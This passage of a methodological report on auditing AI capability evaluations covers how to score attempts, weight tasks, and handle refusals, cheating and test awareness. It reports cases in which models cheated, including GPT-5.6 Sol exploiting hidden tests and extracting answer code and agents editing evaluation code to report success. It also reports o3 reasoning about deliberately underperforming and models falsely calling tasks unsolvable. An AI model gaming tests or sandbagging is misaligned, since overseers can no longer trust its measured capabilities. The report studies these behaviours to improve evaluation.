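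Fiedler therefore recommends that auditors report the judge's TPR, FPR and *J* for each model, with intervals, and weaken their claims when *J* is low or differs between models. Good values do not guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, *J* was higher and did not clearly differ between the models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

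Sometimes, when an automatic scorer is unreliable, auditors should not report a rate. For *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a scorer to detect whether models had reproduced the key lines of a known software fix. In the samples that people checked, the scorer caught only one of the five responses that had reproduced those lines, and both of its detections for one model were wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore left open how often models reproduced the fix. If they had trusted the scorer, they could have reported that reproduction was very rare.

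### Choosing the summary measure

Once each attempt has a verdict, auditors still have to choose a summary measure.

| Measure | What it describes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | One attempt at an average task | Ordinary use |
| Best of *k* | At least one success in *k* attempts | Attackers who can retry and can tell when they have succeeded |
| All of *k* | Success in every one of *k* attempts | Work that nobody checks |
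| Worst case | The highest harm rate among several attacks, settings or groups of tasks | Safeguards that have to hold everywhere |
| Partial credit | The average share of a task completed | Finding out how far a system gets |
| Difference | Extra successes per 100 tasks | Estimating a practical effect |
| Ratio | Relative change in the success rate | Judging how much of a risk a safeguard removes |

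The first three can differ widely on the same runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7 percent of single attempts. It solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts and solved 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. The gap between the two models is about 15 percentage points in mean success rate and about 37 in the share of tasks solved every time.

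Differences between models can also disappear when only the best of several attempts counts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on tasks of this kind. The training raised the mean success rate by 4 to 15 points in each of five business areas. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when the best of 5 attempts was scored, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at best of 20. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

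If reports don't name the measure they use, comparing their results can hide or reverse even a large gap between agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one coding agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average and another solved 63.5 percent. Yet the weaker agent's best-of-5 rate (tasks solved in at least one of five runs) was 52.9 percent, higher than the stronger agent's all-of-5 rate (tasks solved in all five) of 49.1 percent. A mean is also unreliable if it comes from one run per task. Over ten full benchmark runs, an unchanged agent's lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

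A worst-case rate depends on how many cases the auditors test. If ten attacks each have a true success rate of 20 percent and auditors try each on a separate sample of 100 requests, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 26 percent on average, through chance alone. A team that tries more attacks will tend to report a higher worst case, so the target should specify the number of attacks. As with tuned prompts, retesting the attack that scored highest on fresh requests removes the upward bias from selecting it.

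Partial credit depends on how a team divides a task into parts. Li and colleagues give no partial credit, because an agent that refunds the right customer but also alters someone else's record has not done the job. An agent that passes each of five independent checks 90 percent of the time earns 90 percent partial credit on average, but passes all five only 59 percent of the time. A compromise is to score each run between 0 and 1 and set a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a pass mark of 0.75 and tests how other marks change the ranking of models. The rankings agree well at marks of 0.70 and 0.80, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order), but the correlation falls to 0.80 at a mark of 0.60.

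Choosing between a difference and a ratio can also reverse a conclusion. If one safeguard cuts an attack's success rate from 40 to 20 percent and another cuts a different attack's rate from 4 to 1 percent, the first has the larger difference and the second has the larger relative effect. The size of the effect also depends on the number of attempts. A safeguard that cuts the chance of success per attempt from 2 to 1 percent halves the risk from a single request, but it only lowers the best-of-392 rate from nearly 100 to 98 percent, so it gives little protection against an attacker who can make 392 attempts.

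### How the tasks are weighted

An average over tasks also depends on how much each task counts. Yang and colleagues tested whether models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark, than on similar tasks outside it, which might be a sign that they had memorised the benchmark. They matched each benchmark task with an outside task from the same repository (the code for one software project). The model read a description of a bug and had to name the file that needed fixing. The analysis covered 100 pairs from ten repositories.

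The gap between benchmark and matched task was averaged in two ways. The pair-weighted gap is the mean over all 100 pairs, so a repository with many pairs counts for more. The repository-balanced gap is the mean of the ten repositories' own mean gaps, so every repository counts equally. For example, if there were only two repositories, one with 80 pairs and a mean gap of 20 points and the other with 20 pairs and a mean gap of −10 points, the pair-weighted gap would be 14 points and the repository-balanced gap would be 5.

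In Yang and colleagues' data the estimates themselves were close, but the intervals were not. These are the results for GPT-4.1, in points.

| Measure | Pair-weighted gap (95% interval) | Repository-balanced gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct file among three guesses (main measure) | 10.0 (−3.0 to 23.0) | 10.9 (−11.6 to 33.4) |
| First guess correct | 16.0 (2.0 to 30.0) | 13.8 (−5.1 to 32.8) |

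On first guesses, an auditor who used pair weights would report that GPT-4.1 does better on the benchmark, while one who balanced the repositories would report no clear result. Yang and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the weights alone, because they also calculated the intervals differently. The pair-weighted interval treats the pairs as unrelated, while the balanced one accounts for there being only ten repositories. The researchers added the balanced analysis after the fact, and on their main measure the result is inconclusive with either weighting.

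The choice between pair weights and equal weights depends on the work of interest. Pair weights reflect the mix of tasks in the sample, so they are appropriate if that mix resembles the work of interest. Equal weights describe an average repository, and they count a repository with three pairs as much as one with 30. Teams can also change the weights by accident. If a team runs hard tasks ten times and easy ones twice, then averages over all the runs, each hard task gets five times the weight of an easy one. Milletarì and Kundu avoid this by calculating the chosen measure for each task before averaging over tasks.

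The same order matters for the margin of error when the result is meant to describe a wider population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a mean success rate of 48 percent. The standard error was 7.3 points when they treated the data as 20 tasks, and 2.5 points when they wrongly treated it as 400 independent results. Repeating runs gives a more precise estimate of how a system does on the tested tasks, but a precise estimate for the wider population also requires more tasks.

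### What item-level logs can repair

Two teams that used different scoring rules can sometimes agree on one afterwards and recalculate their results. This requires item-level logs, which record every attempt at every task instead of only the totals.

| What differs between two audits | Can the teams repair it afterwards? | What the logs must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts per task | Yes, down to the smaller number | The result of every attempt |
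| Weighting of tasks | Yes, if both tested every relevant group | Task identifiers and groups |
| Pass mark for partial credit | Yes | Raw scores, or the result of each check |
| Difference or ratio | Yes | Both success rates, with counts |
| Judge or success criteria | Yes, by scoring again | Complete outputs and, for agents, the final state of the environment |
| Tasks | Only for tasks that both used | The full text of the tasks |
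| System, tools or token budget | Usually not | |

For the number of attempts there are exact formulas, which Bjarnason and colleagues and Milletarì and Kundu both use. Suppose a system succeeded in *c* of *N* independent attempts at a task, and write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For any *k* up to *N*, the estimates are:

- best of *k* = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)
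- all of *k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

With four successes in 20 attempts, the best-of-5 estimate is 1 − 4,368/15,504, or 72 percent, and the all-of-5 estimate is zero. The team averages each estimate over all tasks. The formulas don't apply if the system learned from earlier attempts, for instance because the auditors told it which answers were wrong. A team that stopped each task at the first success can calculate best of *k* for smaller numbers of attempts, but it lacks the information needed for all of *k*.

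The formula can use results from many attempts to estimate the success rate for fewer, but not for more. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, the formula gives a best-of-*k* estimate of zero for every *k* up to 20, but those failures are weak evidence about 392 attempts. A task with a 1 percent chance of success produces 20 straight failures 82 percent of the time, yet 392 attempts would almost certainly include a success. With a verdict on each of method A's 392 responses, a researcher could calculate its average one-attempt rate and compare that with method B's 0.31, but could not determine from method B's single response per request what it would have achieved with 392.

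A new judge can score old outputs if the team kept them in full. If the log contains only "success" and "failure", no one can check whether the judge was wrong or label the responses by hand. The log should also mark refusals and suspected cheating separately, so that another team can count them by its own rule. Teams can easily drop requests that don't fit the success criteria afterwards, such as the two harmless ones about politics, but they need new runs to add requests that nobody tested.

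Chouldechova and colleagues say that problems with either of their conditions often cannot feasibly be fixed afterwards unless researchers have logged their data in great detail. In the literature they reviewed, definitions of attack success were often ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation. They ran their own experiments because reanalysing the existing logs was not enough.

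## What counts when a run does not go to plan?

In Team B's audit, a run should end with the model either finding the hidden password or failing to find it. Some runs go differently. The model refuses to start, copies the password from the scoring program, or loses its connection to the target machine. Each of these is a deviation, because it changes what the outcome means or leaves the run without one. (Drug trials use "protocol deviation" for any breach of the trial's rules, which is a different idea. Kahan and colleagues give the example of improper consent, which breaches the rules but usually doesn't change what the patient's result means.)

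### Seven deviations to plan for

| Deviation | Example | Effect on the score if nobody handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task or quietly does something else | Lowers it |
| Cheating | The model reads the answer file or tampers with the scorer | Raises it |
| Test awareness | The model's reasoning mentions that this is probably a test | Could go either way |
| Exhausted budget | The tokens or the time run out halfway | Lowers it |
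| Tool or sandbox failure | A program is missing or the connection drops | Usually lowers it |
| Safeguard stepping in | A filter blocks one of the model's replies | Lowers it |
| Model update | The provider changes the model between two runs | Could go either way |

Refusals are easy to overlook because scoring programs usually record them as ordinary failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites a case from AISI in which a model refused about 30 percent of its tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. Some refusals are only partial. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) distinguishes models that object but then make real progress from those that avoid the task without saying so and those that never try.

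Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected several evaluators' examples of other deviations. Agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs, took software fixes from later versions of the code, and changed the evaluation code to report success. In some tests, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Test awareness can lower a score as well as raise it. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a good performance would be penalised.

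Whether an event is a deviation depends on the target. ICH lets researchers define a trial's treatment as a drug plus background therapy "dosed as required", in which case a change in the background dose is part of the treatment. Similarly, if Team B defines its system as the model with production filters and a budget of 10 million tokens, a blocked reply or an exhausted budget is part of how that system performs. If Team B wants to know what the model could do without filters or with unlimited tokens, the same events interrupt the measurement.

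### Deviations are not missing data

ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, which are data that would have been meaningful for the target but that nobody collected. If a cancer patient switches to another treatment during the trial, the switch is an intercurrent event. If the trial ends before anyone can observe a cancer patient's outcome, that patient's data are missing.

A refusal counts as observed data, not missing data, because the auditors know what happened. An outcome is missing if the model finishes a task but a faulty disk then destroys the record. A sandbox crash halfway through a run is harder to classify. Like a patient's death in a clinical trial, it leaves no final outcome to collect, but the auditors can restart the run.

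A gap in a log can matter for one target and not for another. Suppose a filter blocks the model at step 12 of a 32-step attack, and the auditors stop recording there. They have all the data they need to measure how far the system gets before a filter blocks it. But if they want to know whether the attack eventually succeeds despite the filter, the outcome is missing, because the model might have found another way.

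Auditors should therefore record why each run stopped. ICH notes that a patient recorded as "loss to follow-up" may have given up on a drug that wasn't working. Similarly, a run recorded as "run incomplete" may have stopped because the agent deleted a file the sandbox needed. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, which is harmless only if the runs stopped for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour.

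### Five strategies

Kahan and colleagues illustrate ICH's five strategies with one patient in a trial that compares scores after two months. The patient scores 3 after one month, stops the treatment, and scores 5 after two months.

| Strategy | Value used for the patient | AI counterpart | Part of the target it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | 5, the score at two months | Use the final result, whatever happened on the way | System under test, which now includes the event |
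| Composite | 0, which the investigators assign to anyone who stops | Count the event as a failure | Outcome |
| While on treatment | 3, the last score before stopping | Use the progress made before the event | Outcome |
| Hypothetical | 9, an estimate of the score if the patient had continued | Use the result the run would have had without the event | System under test or its conditions |
| Principal stratum | None, since the patient is outside the population | Use only tasks on which the event would not happen | Task population |

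The last column reflects Zeng's argument that intercurrent events only modify the parts of a treatment effect and are not a separate part themselves. An auditor who chooses a strategy therefore also has to rewrite another line of the target.

The **treatment policy** strategy suits a buyer who wants to know how often a system delivers a result, with all its refusals, filters and tool errors included. Auditors have to record the final result of every run, and the same events have to happen in real use as in the test. Cheating may not meet the second condition, because a model that copies the answer from a hidden test file is scored as a success, but a customer's task doesn't come with such a file. The strategy also can't be used for a crash that leaves no final result.

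Team B uses the **composite** strategy when it counts refusals as failures. This strategy requires no assumptions about unobserved results, but ICH asks that the assigned value reflect a real lack of benefit. A refusal gives the user nothing, so "failure" is a fair description. But counting a crash of the auditors' own server as a failure would make the model's score depend partly on the quality of the server. Kahan and colleagues also warn against using the strategy for an event that can affect only one of the groups being compared. For example, if auditors compare two scaffolds and only one has web access, only that one can lose points for looking up answers online.

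Under the **while-on-treatment** strategy, an auditor can report how many steps of a long attack a system completed before its budget ran out. This requires a measure of progress during the run, so the strategy doesn't work for a task scored only as pass or fail at the end. It can also mislead when the events that cut runs short come earlier for one system than for another. If agents make more mistakes late in a run, a system that a filter stops early will seem more careful. ICH therefore recommends also reporting when these events happened.

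**Hypothetical.** Auditors estimate what would have happened without the event, such as how often a model would solve the tasks if it never refused. Kahan and colleagues say researchers should specify what would prevent the event, because different ways of preventing it can lead to different outcomes. Auditors could reword the request, turn off a filter or test a version of the model without refusal training. In a drug trial, estimating the unobserved result requires assumptions that the trial's data can't test. When a tool breaks, auditors can often avoid such assumptions by repairing it and running the task again. The strategy fits audits less well if preventing the event changes the system. A version without refusal training has different weights, so it may perform differently for reasons unrelated to refusals. Test awareness is even harder to handle. Auditors can make a test more realistic,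 but unless they can reliably remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested, its success rate without that suspicion is not a well-defined target.

**Principal stratum.** In a trial of fluids during emergency bowel surgery, surgeons cancelled some operations after patients had been assigned to a group. The fluids can't help a patient who has no operation, so the target covers only patients who would have surgery whichever group they were assigned to. When comparing two AI models, the equivalent target covers only tasks that neither model would refuse.

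Scoring each model only on the tasks it attempts can make equally capable models look different. Suppose two models receive the same 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and each solves 80 percent of the easy tasks and 20 percent of the hard tasks it attempts. One refuses 40 of the hard tasks and solves 42 of the remaining 60, or 70 percent. The other attempts all 100 and solves 50 percent. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in which tasks they attempted, since both solve 70 percent of the 60 tasks that both attempt.

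Drug trials can't observe which patients belong to a principal stratum, whereas auditors can give every task to both models. But a model may refuse a task in one run and attempt it in the next, so each task has a probability of refusal rather than a fixed place inside or outside the stratum. Auditors could define the stratum as the tasks that neither model refused in any of, say, five runs, and they should report what share of all tasks it covers.

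### One hundred runs under three rules

In another invented audit, Team B gives a model 50 short tasks and 50 long ones.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Tried and failed | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Refused | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Sandbox crashed | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The success rate depends on what Team B does with the last two outcomes.

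| Rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and crashes count as failures | 48 / 100 | 48% |
| Refusals count as failures, crashes are left out | 48 / 90 | 53% |
| Refusals and crashes are left out | 48 / 75 | 64% |

The rates differ by up to 16 points, more than the margin of error of about ten points for 100 tasks. Leaving out the refusals and crashes also reduces the share of long tasks from half of the runs to 41 percent. If Team B weights its rates for short and long tasks (82 and 39 percent) equally, the average is 60 percent, so almost four points of the 64 percent come from having fewer long tasks. Reweighting corrects for length but not for other differences, for example if the sandbox tends to crash on the hardest long tasks.

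The best way to handle crashes is to rerun the tasks. If the model then solved three of the ten crashed tasks, the success rate, counting refusals as failures, would be 51 percent. If Team B can't rerun them, it can still report a range, from 48 percent if the model had failed all ten to 58 percent if it had solved them all.

### METR's three figures for one model

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three time horizons that differ only in how METR treated cheating. A time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

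METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent harness. On some tasks, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

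| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Composite |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Hypothetical, with a strong assumption |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Treatment policy |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is more than 20 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

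Discarding the cheating attempts works only if the model, without cheating, would have done about as well on those runs as on the others of similar length. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results, so once it discards a run, the remaining runs fill the gap. The dupilumab investigators did much the same when they treated measurements after rescue treatment as missing.

An invented example shows how much the success rate can depend on this assumption. In 50 runs on long tasks, a model solves 10 honestly, fails 10 without cheating and passes 30 by cheating. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the team discards the 30 runs. Discarding them amounts to assuming that the model would have solved 15 of the 30 honestly. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, it might have solved only 3, for a rate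 of 26 percent. If it cheats because the shortcut is quicker, it might have solved 27, for a rate of 74 percent. The team can't tell from the 50 results alone which of these rates is right.

Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. This is why the interval goes up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The result depends too heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another team could get a different horizon even with the same rule. METR instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond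 the best existing models in software and research work.

Counting cheating as failure is not the cautious choice for a safety decision, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do. Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated without cheating. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the opposite view, that success by an unforeseen shortcut is still a sign of capability. They reply that a test is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere, so it matters whether the model would still succeed if the environment changed slightly. This is a good reason not to count exploiting the scorer as solving a software task. The exploit may still be evidence of hacking skill, which auditors can report separately.

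### Finding deviations in transcripts

To apply any of these rules, auditors have to know which runs deviated from the plan. They learn this from transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. Some runs use 100 million tokens or more per task, so evaluators often use scanners, which are programs or language models that search transcripts for particular events.

Keyword searches miss many refusals. Dubois and colleagues, in a guide from AISI, METR and other organisations, describe a hacking test with unexpectedly low scores. Researchers read some of the transcripts and found refusals, but a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few, because models refuse in many different ways. A language model given written definitions of each kind of refusal agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 400 samples. When the researchers reviewed its results, they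 also found models that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they added this to the definition.

Their advice and that of Kirgis and colleagues includes several points that apply to most deviations:

- Give whoever reviews a transcript the full instructions that the model received, because a shortcut may be allowed in one task and forbidden in another.
- Look closely at suspicious runs, such as successes in very few steps.
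- Have people label a sample without seeing the scanner's verdicts, and include runs that the scanner didn't flag.
- Validate the scanner again if the model behind it changes.
- Count deviations separately among successes and failures. If nearly all the cheating attempts failed anyway, they did little to inflate the score.

Test awareness is harder to detect. Scanners can look for words such as "test" or "scenario" or remarks about the purpose of an evaluation, but Dubois and colleagues list the best method as an open question. A model that mentions a test may not behave differently, and scanners can miss one that behaves differently without saying so, especially if the auditors can't see its private reasoning. METR, which could read Sol's reasoning, observed a substantial amount of reasoning about the evaluation environment. Auditors can report how many runs contain such signs and how their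 results compare with the rest. They shouldn't conclude that awareness caused the difference, since some tasks may look more like tests. They should also check for obvious clues. In one benchmark, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark".

Scanner errors, like a judge's errors, affect the final result. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks and compared their verdicts with human labels. One scanner looked for cases where a model had access to information that let it pass without doing the intended task. With GPT-5.4, the scanner caught 70 percent of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 84 percent of the other transcripts (its specificity). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its sensitivity was 42 percent and its specificity 95 percent. The scanner for tool failures caught 74 percent of them with GPT-5.4 and 17 percent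 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Suppose a team counts cheating as failure and relies on such a scanner. Let *h* be the share of runs with an honest success and *k* the share in which the model succeeded by cheating. The team should expect to report a success rate of

*h* × specificity + *k* × (1 − sensitivity)

The table applies this to two invented models, each with 70 apparent successes in 100 runs, on the assumption that the scanners would be as accurate here as in Mohl and colleagues' test.

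| | Model that cheated in 20 of its 70 successes | Model that never cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 50% | 70% |
| Reported with the GPT-5.4 scanner | 48% | 59% |
| Reported with the Sonnet 4.6 scanner | 59% | 67% |

Two teams with the same runs and the same rule would report 48 and 59 percent for the model that cheats. The GPT-5.4 scanner comes close to the correct rate only because its errors nearly cancel out. It also lowers the honest model's rate by 11 points.

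Mohl and colleagues consider human checks important for any flagged transcript. For the cheating model, the GPT-5.4 scanner would flag 22 apparent successes. Human readers could clear the 8 honest ones, which would raise the reported rate to 56 percent. Six undetected cheats would remain among the other 48 successes. Reading half of those 48 would turn up about three cheats, enough for a rough correction. But Mohl and colleagues calculate that measuring a scanner's sensitivity precisely takes about 100 confirmed cases, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains the flaw. Human readers also miss things in long transcripts and disagree about borderline cases.

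Some detectors return a probability, so auditors also have to choose a cut-off. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, prompts detectors for a probability from 0 to 100 that a transcript shows "reward hacking or evaluation gaming". That category includes deliberate underperformance and flattery of evaluators, neither of which clearly fits METR's definition of cheating. Two teams need the same definition of cheating because it is part of the target, but they can use different scanners and cut-offs as long as each team measures its errors.

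### Setting rules in advance

METR already had a standard rule when it tested Sol. A team without one could look at the three figures first and then find a good argument for the one it preferred, even with no intention to mislead. ICH warns that changing the target midway can reduce a trial's credibility. Auditors can guard against this by publishing their rules beforehand, so that others can check them. Team B's rules might look like this:

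| Event | Team B's rule |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Count as a failure |
| Cheating | Count as a failure, and also report the rate with cheating as success |
| Signs of test awareness | Keep the result, and report how many runs had such signs |
| Exhausted budget | Count as a failure, and record the progress made |
| Fault in Team B's tools or sandbox | Repeat up to twice, then report the outcome as missing |
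| Crash caused by the model's own actions | Count as a failure |
| Filter blocks a reply | Let the run continue and use the final result |
| Model update | Report the runs before and after it separately |

When Team B detects cheating, it should normally let the run finish and keep the scorer's verdict, so that anyone can recalculate the result under another rule. But it should immediately stop any run that threatens systems outside the test. The final report should give the number and timing of each kind of event for each system, as ICH asks for each group in a trial.

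No list will be complete. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even rigorous evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Auditors can also miss bugs in their own software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major bug in one agent's scaffold only after the evaluation was finished, and removed that scaffold from the analysis. For unforeseen events, ICH asks researchers to explain how their way of handling the event changes the target as well as the analysis, and usually to amend the protocol.

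Suppose Team B discovers after 60 runs that somebody left a copy of the passwords on the target machine. It should choose a new rule before recalculating any scores, preferably with help from someone who hasn't seen the results. It should then apply the rule to every system and every finished run, record the date of the change, and report results under both the old and new rules. If Team B deletes the file and repeats the affected tasks, its target is still the share of tasks on which the model finds and exploits a flaw. If it keeps the runs and counts a copied password as a success, the target becomes the share of tasks on which the model gets the password by any means.

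## How can separate teams fix the same target before testing?

Teams A and B reported 62 and 41 percent for the same model because each had chosen its target separately. To get comparable results next time, they have to agree in writing on every part of the target before either starts testing.

The teams should start with the decision their result will inform. Suppose a security firm wants to know whether it can assign routine break-in tests to Model X as sold. The firm will ask only once, and a refusal is no help to it, so both teams adopt Team B's rules, which allow one attempt per task and count refusals as failures. Team A can still estimate its preferred rate as a second, separately named target, as long as it finishes all the first attempts before making any second attempts.

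### A specification that either team could run

Everything in this table must be identical for both teams.

| Part of the target | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| System under test | Model X, snapshot of 2 June, through the developer's own API with production filters on; temperature 1, high reasoning effort; attached system prompt, tools and scaffold; all runs between 6 and 17 July |
| Construct | Finding a flaw in a program on another machine and using it to read a hidden password. Not covered: deceiving people, avoiding detection, attacks across several machines |
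| Task population | A sealed pool of 1,200 tasks. Half take a professional between ten minutes and two hours, and half between two and 12 hours |
| Elicitation | Attached prompt; one attempt of up to 10 million tokens; no feedback on answers; no internet access |
| Comparator | None; the result is an absolute success rate |
| Success | The system submits the correct password and got it through a flaw in the target program |
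| Deviations | Refusal, cheating, exhausted budget or a crash the model caused: failure. Blocked reply: the run continues. Fault in the team's own equipment: repeat up to twice, then missing. Model update: report the runs before and after it separately |
| Summary measure | Tasks solved divided by tasks with an outcome; every task counts equally; 95 percent interval for the whole pool |

To decide whether something belongs in this table, the teams can ask whether changing it would change the success rate they would get with unlimited runs and perfect scoring. A higher token limit would change that rate, so the limit must be identical, but each team may use its own scanner for cheating because the choice of scanner wouldn't affect it. The teams simply record anything they can't control or will need only if the results disagree.

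| Part of the target | May differ | Only recorded |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Account and time of day | Precision, engine and hardware, if known; replies to the stability prompts |
| Task population | Which 200 tasks each team draws at random | Any task that a team member had seen before |
| Elicitation | The computers that run the tools | Tokens used in each run |
| Success | The program that compares passwords | Disputed cases and how the team settled them |
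| Deviations | The scanner for cheating and refusals, with measured errors | Number and timing of each kind of event |
| Summary measure | Statistical software | Results under other rules, such as leaving out refusals |

Both tables leave the details of the system to the identity record, which each team fills in and attaches.

A specification can seem precise to the people who wrote it and still be ambiguous. The teams can test theirs by separately scoring the same 40 old transcripts, chosen to include refusals, suspected cheating and crashes. They can then rewrite the line that caused each disagreement. Agreement on all 40 would be encouraging, but the teams could still disagree on up to about 7 percent of such transcripts.

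### What existing instruments settle

Several organisations have published guidance or forms that cover parts of this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted NIST AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (31 March 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary practices in three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the draft in its own guidance, which still linked to it in July 2026.

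The Network's guidance covers automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards, propensities and human uplift, as well as how to interpret results. Model X works as an agent in this audit, so the audit is outside the guidance's scope, although the Network says many of the practices also apply to agents. AISI says the Network's members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents.

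*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, evaluators preregister by filing a time-stamped plan before they collect any data. The protocol also separates a project's purpose from its technical objectives, because many evaluators decide what to measure without saying why. It uses "estimator" for the main result of an evaluation, which can be a benchmark score, an estimate of risk or a model that predicts performance on new tasks, but unlike ICH it has no separate term for the quantity being estimated. If Teams A and B had each registered their original plans and followed them perfectly, they would still have reported 62 and 41 percent, though readers could have seen why the results differed.

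Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, start from results that are already public. Their system gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and traces each score to a benchmark, a subset of its tasks and a scoring rule. The published record turns out to be thin:

- 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The output limit is missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent.
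- For benchmarks of agents, every result lacks both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.
- Where a developer and an outside evaluator reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave 16.6 percent of them on average.
- No benchmark's record has a link to a preregistration. (Some evaluators may have registered plans that the system doesn't link to.)

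The system also has a comparability signal, which flags scores for the same model, benchmark and scoring rule if they differ by more than 5 percent between set-ups or organisations, and lists the settings that differ. Only 1.8 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same scoring rule, 94 differed by more than 5 percent.

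The signal doesn't account for sampling error, so not all of those 94 groups have different targets. If two teams each test the same system on 200 random tasks and its true success rate is 41 percent, their results will differ by more than five points about three times in ten. Two audits with different targets can also get similar scores, in which case the signal won't flag them. The signal is a good reason to check the settings, but readers still have to compare the targets.

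| Part of the target | The Network's guidance | PREP-Eval | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | Log version, provider, settings and safeguards | Identify the system and justify the choice | Standardised model name, basic settings |
| Construct and tasks | Define the construct and what the test leaves out | Justify the method; follow the planned sampling | Benchmark, subset and stated purpose |
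| Elicitation | Tune on separate tasks; record what was tried | Left to the team's plan | Prompt and reasoning settings, if published |
| Comparator | Consider human or AI baselines | Not well suited to uplift studies | Other published scores |
| Judge | Same criteria and graders for every model; check against people | Set up and test before the full run | Judge's configuration, if published |
| Deviations | Look for refusals, cheating and test awareness | Explain departures from the plan | Left to linked documents |
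| Summary measure | State the metric and how attempts are combined | Specify the analysis before registering | Scoring rule attached to every score |

The largest gap is in how to count cheating and refusals. The Network tells evaluators only how to find them, and METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much results depend on how they are counted. PREP-Eval requires teams to explain where they departed from their plan, but this doesn't cover cheating by the model, which can happen even when the team follows its plan exactly.

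The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code for developers. According to the Network, its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is correct for the system and conditions tested, and external validity if the result also holds in real use. Carro and colleagues add that signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk. These requirements would rule out much of the reporting that Reuel and colleagues found, but they don't give two evaluators a common target. Teams A and B could both have met them with their original audits.

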